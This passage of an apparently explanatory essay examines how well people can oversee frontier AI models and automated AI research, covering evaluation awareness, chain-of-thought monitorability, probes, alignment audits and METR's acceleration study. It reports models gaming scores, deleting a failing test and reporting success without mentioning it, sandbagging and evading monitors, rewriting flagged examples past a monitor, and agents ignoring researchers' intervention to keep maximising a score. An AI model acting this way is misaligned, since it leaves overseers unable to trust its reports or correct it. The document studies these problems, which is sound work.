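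Signs that the model was aware of being tested appeared in 7.6% of turns, mostly without the model writing anything about a test. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. About 29% of conversations had at least one turn with unspoken awareness. In 465 real coding sessions, by contrast, only seven of roughly 2,700 turns showed any unspoken awareness, and the model never mentioned being tested. The difference suggests that the verbaliser was detecting something real about the tests, although the coding sessions were less dramatic than many of the test scenarios.

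Anthropic considers 29% low enough that, with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. Whether it is low enough depends on which conversations make up the 29%. Suppose a misaligned model resists shutdown in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. Developers have about a 97% chance of seeing it resist at least once if it recognises 29 out of 100 test conversations, but only about a 40% chance if it recognises 90.

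Anthropic found that the model's unspoken awareness of being tested was particularly common in tests of self-preservation and of high-stakes work with a lot of autonomy, where a hidden fault would matter most. The model's alignment scores in those tests were not obviously different from its scores elsewhere, which is mildly reassuring.

Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic found directions in the internal signals of an early version of the model that corresponded to recognising tests, then weakened the signals along those directions. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

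Anthropic had found a similar effect in Opus 4.6 and offered two explanations, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The tests might make the model look safer than it is in real use. Alternatively, reasoning about whether a request is a test might be one of the ways the model recognises misuse, and it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thought it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is right. He also noted that the suppression reduced Opus 4.6's statements about being tested more than its unspoken awareness, so these experiments may understate how much awareness affects behaviour.

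The problem continued in later models. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". A review on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 too.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought records some of a model's reasoning before it acts. Developers usually have another model read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute calls the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal at present, useful for detecting reward hacking and models that change their behaviour in tests.

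The case for trusting a model's chain of thought depends on the rule that training should not reward the reasoning itself. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says this was mainly to avoid later pressure to break the rule, for instance by training the model to make its reasoning more presentable.

Even untouched reasoning is an incomplete record. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. Anthropic relies instead on the more modest claim that if a model's written text contains no trace of a plan with many dependent steps, the model has probably not worked one out. A network can do only so much work in a single pass before it writes the next token, so such a plan usually has to go through the text.

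Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning means what it appears to mean by replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it had not been relying on a hidden code in the wording. Reasoning that shows no sign of scheming is therefore decent evidence against a complicated plot, but weaker evidence against something simple, such as deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging).

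Developers can also accidentally break the rule against training on a model's reasoning. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how the models reason, but thinks it may have somewhat affected their ability to keep secrets.

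Early in its training, Mythos Preview also learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from models before them. Models further back in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Training on transcripts could pass a habit of leaving things out from one model to the next, though nobody has shown that this happened.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

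In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how far a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. Astra includes less of this information and has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for this control, up from 16.1% for Sol.

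When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests. It found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

These qualifications are fair, but the system card also reports a decline in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, where the model was not instructed to hide. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's across most output lengths.

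The decline also makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or its chain of thought may have revealed less, so that a monitor reading it caught 40% of cases instead of 80%. OpenAI's other tests suggest that at least some of the improvement is real, but the flags alone cannot show how much.

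Pachocki gives three causes for the longer trend. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. And they can do more without writing any reasoning. Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. He thinks these problems may be solvable, and OpenAI is trying to combine reading models' reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals.

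A new architecture could make models' reasoning much harder to monitor than it already is. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers claims that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which can run signals through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Several safety experts feared the precedent more than the effect on Astra, because other companies might extend the technique until people could not see any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

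OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique may have made Astra's thoughts less transparent, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that it did not intend this. Even if the change was unintended, it leaves monitors with less written reasoning to check.

### Probes and other internal methods

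Internal methods look for a fault in the network's signals, whether or not the model mentions it. The simplest is a probe. To build one for evaluation awareness, Anthropic generated prompts that presented a situation as a test, along with others that described the same situation without mentioning a test. It then subtracted one set of average signals from the other:

probe direction = average signals on test prompts − average signals on matching ordinary prompts

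The reading for a new text is how strongly its signals point in that direction.

Researchers can also train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the signals down into many separate features. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic used features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour to monitor Mythos Preview during training. The company flagged a transcript if a feature was more active than in 99% of a reference set. A Claude-based program then discarded cases where the model was only reading or writing about the concept, and the most concerning transcripts went to people. In one flagged episode, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched for, and found, files about how its task would be scored.

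The verbaliser picked up an apparent concern about being caught that was missing from Mythos Preview's chain of thought. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The chain of thought showed the deletion but never mentioned grading. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at roughly 10% of tokens and included a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Anthropic did not test whether this concern affected what the model did.

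The methods do not always agree. In the same episode, the autoencoder had an active feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for thinking about a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept. That may be right, but the verbaliser's output can include false details, and nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking. Anthropic also found that its probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results. Developers can be more confident in a case that both methods flag, but they do not know how many cases both miss.

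High readings also do not show how often a model misbehaves. If new transcripts resembled the reference set, about 1% would exceed the 99% threshold for any given feature, even if nothing was wrong. The threshold is still useful for deciding which transcripts to read first.

Knowing what a feature represents is not enough to predict what changing it will do. When Anthropic strengthened a feature associated with a forbidden action, the model often became less likely to take that action, apparently because it noticed the danger more. Strengthening signals for calm and relaxation made destructive actions more common, because the model stopped to think less often. Developers who relied on the labels to decide whether to strengthen or weaken each one would have got some of them backwards. Anthropic found the right direction by experiment, as Millidge recommends when theory is missing.

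Pachocki compares the study of neural networks to neuroscience. Researchers can discover how small mechanisms in a network work, but the network's overall behavior "evades a description we can fully understand". He also says that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and that results become harder to interpret as models become more capable. Developers can use a probe to detect a particular kind of deception, just as doctors can detect an epileptic seizure without a complete theory of the brain. But knowing how some parts of a network work cannot establish that the model has no dangerous aim, because that claim concerns the whole network.

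### Alignment audits

An alignment audit combines several instruments to judge a whole model. Before Anthropic let its staff widely use Mythos Preview as an agent, it held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of check. The team repeated the behavioural tests with evaluation awareness suppressed, tried to persuade the model to steal its own parameters, and replayed a week of real coding requests. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

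The audit found that the model sometimes made up steps it claimed to have completed, and that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. But the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic gives several reasons in its own review: the automated investigator could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, the worst behaviours were rare, and having only one day encouraged the team to concentrate on obvious failures. Anthropic still thinks the audit was worth doing and plans to repeat it for future models.

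Outside testers found another weakness by starting Mythos Preview partway through an attempt to compromise safety research. An early version continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its output did not match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The testers note that a model might never reach this situation in real use, because it would have to start the attempt itself.

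Auditors can measure how much they miss by looking for planted faults. Taylor thinks they can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it. He thinks faults the model is unaware of, such as misbehaviour that appears only under a particular condition, are usually much harder to find. He also counts the UK AI Security Institute's hardest sandbagging models among the difficult cases. In December 2025 the institute published an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, so some of this measurement is under way. A planted goal may still be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

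Anthropic has a better-calibrated instrument for a narrower fault, reward hacking. It tested its monitor of training transcripts on realistic examples, and the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alarm. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught. With repeated attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of them below that level of alarm. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train models against the monitor. Even so, the test shows that a detection rate can depend on how hard a model tries to avoid detection, as well as on the fault.

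To keep its audits informative, Anthropic keeps three sets of material separate, as researchers do when they test a statistical model. Audits and monitoring are the final test, and nobody adjusts a repair to improve their results. When an audit finds a fault, researchers build a simpler test that reproduces it and use that test to compare repairs. The training data for the repair comes from a third source. Audit results still influence training indirectly, because they determine which faults Anthropic tries to fix.

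Present instruments do less well on independence. Claude models conducted and scored the main behavioural tests, helped to sort the internal readings, and supplied the verbaliser. The LessWrong review of the Opus 4.8 card argues that agreement between such evaluators may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic partly addressed this by also running the public version of its audit tool, Petri, with investigators from two companies and scorers from three. An early version of Mythos Preview was at or near the top in that comparison too, so its good scores did not come only from Claude models judging another Claude model.

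In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The revision was sensible, but verbal grades like these do not show what chance of misalignment would be too high for the next step.

### How the instruments could get weaker

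*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether today's oversight methods would last, using a review of published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers intervene. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that existing methods largely work well for today's systems. The concern is that newer methods are not mature enough to replace the existing ones if those weaken.

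The report identifies more than twenty ways this could happen, including these:

- Models could reason in hidden internal states instead of text.
- They could store memories in a form that people cannot read, or keep updating their parameters after release. An audit would then describe a model that had since changed.
- They could become better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour.
- Further training could change how a network represents concepts, which might make internal methods harder to use.
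- They could work with more autonomy in more complicated settings, where harmful actions are less obvious.

Developers might lose some oversight without noticing, because several changes could happen together and they do not routinely track many of the properties involved. The report's likelihood ratings cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research, so they provide little information about the later generations of AI systems that most worry critics of continual correction.

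The experts disagreed about how much would go wrong. Some of their disputes are about the technology, such as whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning and how much models will rely on concepts that people do not share. They also disagreed about whether watching and blocking a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. If those measures were enough, developers would need less evidence about the model's aims before using it.

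Experts also disagreed on two questions that affect how much developers can learn from their tests. One is whether misbehaviour in a "honeypot", a test that tempts a model to do something wrong, is evidence of how the model would behave in real use. The other is whether a model trained to be honest about itself would stay honest once deployed. Many thought such training could become central to oversight if developers put enough effort into it, but most versions are still at an early stage.

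Interviews record what specialists expect, so they can't establish how quickly oversight will weaken. But the Astra results came less than four months after the report and moved in the direction it warned about. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers measure these properties in every model and state which ones their safety claims depend on. They also want developers to keep the most fragile signals out of training, and to choose held-out signals that would not fail for the same reasons as those used in training. Taylor adds that researchers should find out which monitoring methods tend to fail together. This would help provide the evidence developers now lack that their methods are independent.

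| Requirement | Behavioural tests | Chain of thought | Internal methods | Alignment audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Better for short tasks than long ones | Better for complicated plans than simple ones | Useful for particular concepts, not the whole network | Broad, but limited by their component tests |
| Calibration | Possible for faults that developers can count | Possible for misbehaviour that developers stage | Little; methods sometimes disagree | Some for planted goals and reward hacking |
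| Transfer to the next model | Weak if it recognises more tests | Weaker in Astra than in Sol | Uncertain if concepts change | Uncertain; Anthropic's 24-hour audit missed the worst behaviour |
| No optimisation against the measure | Partial; results guide repairs | The aim at both companies, with accidental lapses at Anthropic | No direct training on the features at Anthropic | Final tests kept separate at Anthropic, with indirect influence |
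| Independence | Weak when related models test and grade | Partial; hidden reasoning escapes every reader of the text | Partial; the verbaliser is an earlier version of the model | Better with several methods and outside testers |
| Decision rule | OpenAI can block internal use | OpenAI has deadlines for responding to alarms | Mostly a prompt for people to investigate | Anthropic delayed internal use until its review was complete |

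## Whether people can follow the research

These instruments all examine models. To steer the research that produces the models, people also need to know which questions the agents pursued, which ideas they dropped, how they changed an experiment partway through, and why anyone trusted the result. Agents write most of this down, so people could in principle follow them more closely than they could follow human colleagues, but the agents may write far more than anyone can read.

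### The volume of automated research

Lermen estimates how much text a fully automated laboratory would produce. He assumes 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second around the clock:

10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10¹² tokens a day

He compares this with 1,000 full-time researchers who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together they would read 600 million words a week, or roughly 100 million a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, and correcting for that lowers the ratio to about 7,500.

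Lermen expects the ratio to grow. The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022. If the number of agents grew at the same rate, after four years they would write about a million times as much as the researchers could read. More efficient models would increase the ratio further.

Some of Lermen's assumptions lead to a high estimate of how much the agents would write. He assumes that when agents wait for experiments to finish, as they often must, other agents would use the idle computing power, and that enough would remain for the experiments. But his conclusion that nobody could read everything doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Even if each agent averaged only 50 tokens a second, the agents would write nearly 400 times as much as the researchers could read.

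People may not need to read everything, though. Most of the text would be code, failed attempts and reasoning about routine steps, and the head of a human laboratory does not read every colleague's notebook either. Suppose people read only a 500-word write-up of each finding. In a set of real research runs described below, about five agents submitted some 200 findings in 16 hours. At that rate, 10,000 agents would submit 600,000 findings a day, with write-ups totaling 300 million words. That is only about 3.5 times what the 1,000 researchers could read, so reading write-ups instead of full transcripts would remove nearly all of the excess.

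But judging a finding takes longer than reading about it. If the researchers divided all their working hours equally among the findings, they would have about 34 seconds for each.

Random samples can help people find common faults. If 1% of research runs contain a certain fault, 300 randomly chosen runs have a 95% chance of including at least one example, whether the laboratory completed ten thousand runs or ten million. Sampling is much worse at finding a single decision that mattered, such as the choice of a flawed test for the next model. People need to know where to look for such a decision, and they would usually depend on a summary for that.

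By Lermen's figures, a summary would have to cut each agent's daily output from about 65 million words to fewer than 9,000. No person could write that summary, so an AI would have to. The AI would decide what people never see, and people would need to know which errors it tends to miss. Even an accurate summary could leave out rejected alternatives that would have shown a decision was bad.

People may stop checking even when they have time. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation, which found that people check a competent system less after its first few results turn out well. Frequent false alarms make this worse.

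Some employees of AI companies say they are losing track of work done with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work done by models. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual accounts, but the paper also cites randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them much more efficient on average. People may therefore lose some of the skill, as well as the time, that they need to check AI's work.

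### Three automated research runs

Arcadia Impact's alignment team studied what agents do during automated safety research. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how they would be scored. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and the system scored each one on a held-out measure and posted the score to a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's work. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred findings.

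The team found these runs hard to judge. Its best tool so far is a "check-in", in which researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through the run and ask the copy what it is working on. Another model then compares the agent's stated goal and actual behaviour with what the researcher wanted. It gives a score from 0, if the agent is only trying to improve the measurement, to 100, if it is pursuing the intended result.

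In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest of a bundle after seeing part of it. Scores rose steadily, and the human researcher reported that every agent had stayed focused. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had skipped the public test and optimised directly for the held-out score. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, hoping for a lucky result. None of this ruined the run, but the researcher had missed it. The team suspects that researchers who already have an idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

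The goal of another run was to train a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then built harder tests of their own, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. Arcadia considers this by far its most successful run, and thinks the agents did better research because they could no longer raise their score. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. But the agents' descriptions of their work became increasingly hard to understand as they filled with private shorthand, which the team says happens in every run. The researchers thought the work looked reasonable but had trouble verifying it.

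The most open-ended task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken hold among AI safety researchers. A language model judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out how the judge behaved, decided that its scores were noisy, and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score. When the researchers stepped in and asked for good science, the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score.

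A repeat of that run with a different Claude model and no interventions produced the same behaviour. The researcher dismissed the run entirely, but the check-ins showed that the agents did real work at times. One agent, restarted with a fresh context, began collecting data from an online forum. After losing first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score. The team notes that asking for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged the agents to misbehave.

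The researchers missed cheating in a run that looked good and useful work in one that looked worthless. In the failed intervention, people correctly identified the fault but could not correct it while the run continued, so noticing a problem may not be enough to steer the research. Three case studies from one team cannot show how common such problems are, and nobody has measured how often the check-ins are accurate. The team acknowledges that an agent could lie in them.

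One reader argued that an agent's answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what it is doing, and that the hundreds of submissions are a better record. The reader also pointed out that the check-in question about whether the agent would behave differently without competition might itself affect the answer. Comparing the answers with the submissions would help, particularly when an agent describes careful research but its submissions look like attempts to get lucky.

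Another reader suggested having the research agent submit written instructions instead of a finished solution. A second agent would build the solution from the instructions, and only that version would be scored. The research agent would then lose marks if it left out an important step or explained one badly. This could make the work easier to follow, although instructions that another copy of Claude understands may still be obscure to people.

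### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a way to describe whether people are keeping up. They say that someone has oversight of a research process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets:

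oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They also distinguish between how much oversight people achieve and how much they are capable of. A company may have the experts and tools to review a decision but skip the review to save time or money.

More oversight does not necessarily narrow the gap between the number of decisions made and the number reviewed. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 research decisions a week that each need an hour of review, and its staff spend 80 hours reviewing them, which leaves 20 unreviewed. AI then triples the number of decisions to 300. It also frees staff to spend 120 hours on review, and better tools halve the time each review takes. The staff now review 240 decisions, three times as many as before, but leave 60 unreviewed.

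Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would not accept. Better models might also make fewer mistakes. But researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. Faster progress could also make each decision matter more, because a choice about the next model might lead to a larger jump in capability than it would today.

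Chan and colleagues propose metrics for these changes, including the following:

| What people want to know | What they could measure |
|---|---|
| How much of the research AI has taken over | How researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, the use of computing power, and capital's share of research spending |
| Whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research | AI's results on tests of both kinds of research, trials comparing people with AI, and staff surveys |
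| Whether oversight keeps up | AI's role in high-stakes decisions, agents' permissions, attempts by AI to subvert the research, and errors that reviewers missed |

The metrics are most useful together. For example, it would be worrying if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share the most sensitive figures only with auditors or key government officials.

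Studying past errors comes closest to measuring oversight directly. For each defect it had found, a company would record how much human and automated review the defect had received and how long it had gone unnoticed. This would show which kinds of review miss the most, but only for errors that somebody eventually found. A company could get earlier evidence by instructing an AI to sabotage experiments and checking whether the company's usual oversight caught the attempt.

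*Comprehension Audits* objects that a company can't tell from these metrics when to stop. For instance, if the share of AI-written code rises from 80% to 95%, that doesn't show whether anyone still understands the code.

### Auditing what people understand

The paper's alternative is to examine the people responsible for the research. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor selects a contribution, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution is a unit of work that somebody is accountable for and that changes the company's products or beliefs. Agents may have done most of the work in hundreds of separate runs, but the people who directed it and accepted the results are accountable for all of it.

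The auditors study the contribution and then question the researchers who approved it, in a meeting that resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. They get too little notice to learn the material from scratch, and the auditors look for evidence that the researchers understood it when they approved it.

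How deeply they have to understand it depends on the subject:

- They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed.
- They need to be familiar with the key findings and the analysis of the results, and to show that they took due care over them.
- They do not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour better than the rest of the industry can.

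Each important aspect of a contribution needs at least one team member who can answer questions about it, but no one has to know everything. A contribution can pass, pass on condition that the team fixes a minor gap, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on it until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the responsible unit's authority to release anything is suspended, and the company must roll back affected releases and add safeguards. The restrictions stay in force during an appeal. Individual researchers face no discipline for a failed audit, so they have less reason to hide what they do not know.

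The audits are designed to detect widespread loss of understanding, which takes a fairly small sample. If people do not understand 25% of the contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they do not understand 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise them. Seventeen passes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%, so a quarter with no failed audits does not show that people understand nearly everything.

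Comprehension audits have an advantage over most of the metrics because the company agrees beforehand how it will respond to each result. They would also check whether people understand the research, which current measures of automation do not. For example, Anthropic can report that Claude "leads" a piece of research even if the person supervising Claude does not understand the work.

Passing an audit shows that people can explain what they did, but they may still be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, could have explained their theory of the aether very well, even though the aether does not exist. The audits also require outside experts who are as qualified as the staff and can work inside the company for months. If teams often failed, the audits could slow research considerably, though that would be the intended effect.

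### Guiding research while it happens

An audit takes place after people have accepted a piece of work. Human-guided agentic research, a proposed research agenda, would study how people could understand and direct groups of agents before then. Its proponent thinks AI companies mostly treat people as reviewers at the end of the process. That makes human review look like a bottleneck, which companies have an incentive to automate away.

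The agenda distinguishes research with a destination from research with only a direction. An agent trying to make a program run twice as fast has a destination, and a person can test whether the program is that fast. A researcher who follows up an odd result because something seems wrong has only a direction. This work may branch many times, the most promising path may look worse before it looks better, and no score shows that the research has gone off course.

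Errors can also spread further in this kind of work. If agents split a question into three parts, then split each part into three again, and continue for five rounds, they end up with 243 lines of research. A mistaken assumption in one of the first three parts affects 81 of them, and someone who sees only the final results would have to trace the problem back through four earlier decisions. A researcher who uses agents to study the internals of models reports a similar problem in practice. Agents are quick to turn a single finding into a general rule, and a wrong rule that sounds sensible can spoil later research without anyone noticing.

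The agenda includes three kinds of work. Infrastructure would keep a verifiable record of what agents did and let people redirect the agents at a human pace. Interfaces would present the important decisions without hiding the alternatives. Frameworks would give researchers concepts and habits for managing many lines of work at once. The agenda also includes studies with real users, because a tool that makes researchers feel better informed may not help them notice errors.

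Agents can already generate a display of their own work on request, but an agent that was cheating could leave the cheating out. A display that changed every time would also be harder to learn to read.

One critic argued that agents with good research judgement that faithfully pursue people's goals would need no special tools. The agenda answers that even excellent researchers can drift from their original goals, and that nobody would hire a person to do research and then ignore them for months. The critic replied that changing goals can be the whole point of research, because a good researcher may discover something that matters more. The critic also expected better models to make many of the tools obsolete quickly.

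The critic is probably right about agents that people already know to be capable and faithful. But to find out whether agents have those qualities, people need to be able to follow their work. The Arcadia runs show that a good score is not enough to establish this. The objection is therefore a better argument for dropping the tools later than for never building them. It also suggests that the tools should help people judge whether a change of direction was a good idea, since simply preventing such changes could block useful discoveries.

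### METR's study of Anthropic

People outside an AI company have an even harder time following its research because they normally cannot see it at all. The best test so far of what an outsider can learn is the November 2026 study in which METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the study for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

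The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Progress that took a year at the old pace would now take about nine months if the true figure is 1.3, six months if it is 2, and four months if it is 3.

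The result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives more reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

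METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considered this very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

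Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and individual speedups don't show how much faster the company works. The staff's estimate can still be consistent with a much smaller overall speedup. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole process would run about twice as fast.

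Nobody could have reached METR's result from public information alone. The Indian Express reports that the data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that explanation doesn't fit once the internal models are included. Specialists had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

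METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further and saw no significant ones in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Its researchers could not settle the question in eleven weeks, even with access that METR called unprecedented.

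### What the redactions leave

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could only disclose that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

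METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check whether they would have weighed the evidence differently, and such a check is more useful when experts disagree.

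Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, argues that the public received the verdict without the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR (full reply in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both arguments are reasonable. Publishing the details would help people verify the danger, but it would also help competitors add to it. A trusted second reviewer could check the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

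Other critics question what the number means even if it is right. As described earlier, Dean Ball argues that AI may be speeding up tasks that people still specify. METR's evidence partly supports him, since staff said AI mostly assisted people and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But they also described early signs that more independent work was coming.

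Anthropic's earlier reports show why outside reviewers are useful. In a February 2026 report, the company argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. The report also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

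METR also criticised the February report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By November, its own study had found evidence of this. Anthropic planned to revise the February report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes, so the outside criticism had some effect.

The company's August report raised a different problem, because its public version made an uncertain result sound definite. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, which is practically the same as 2.03 given this much uncertainty. METR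 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

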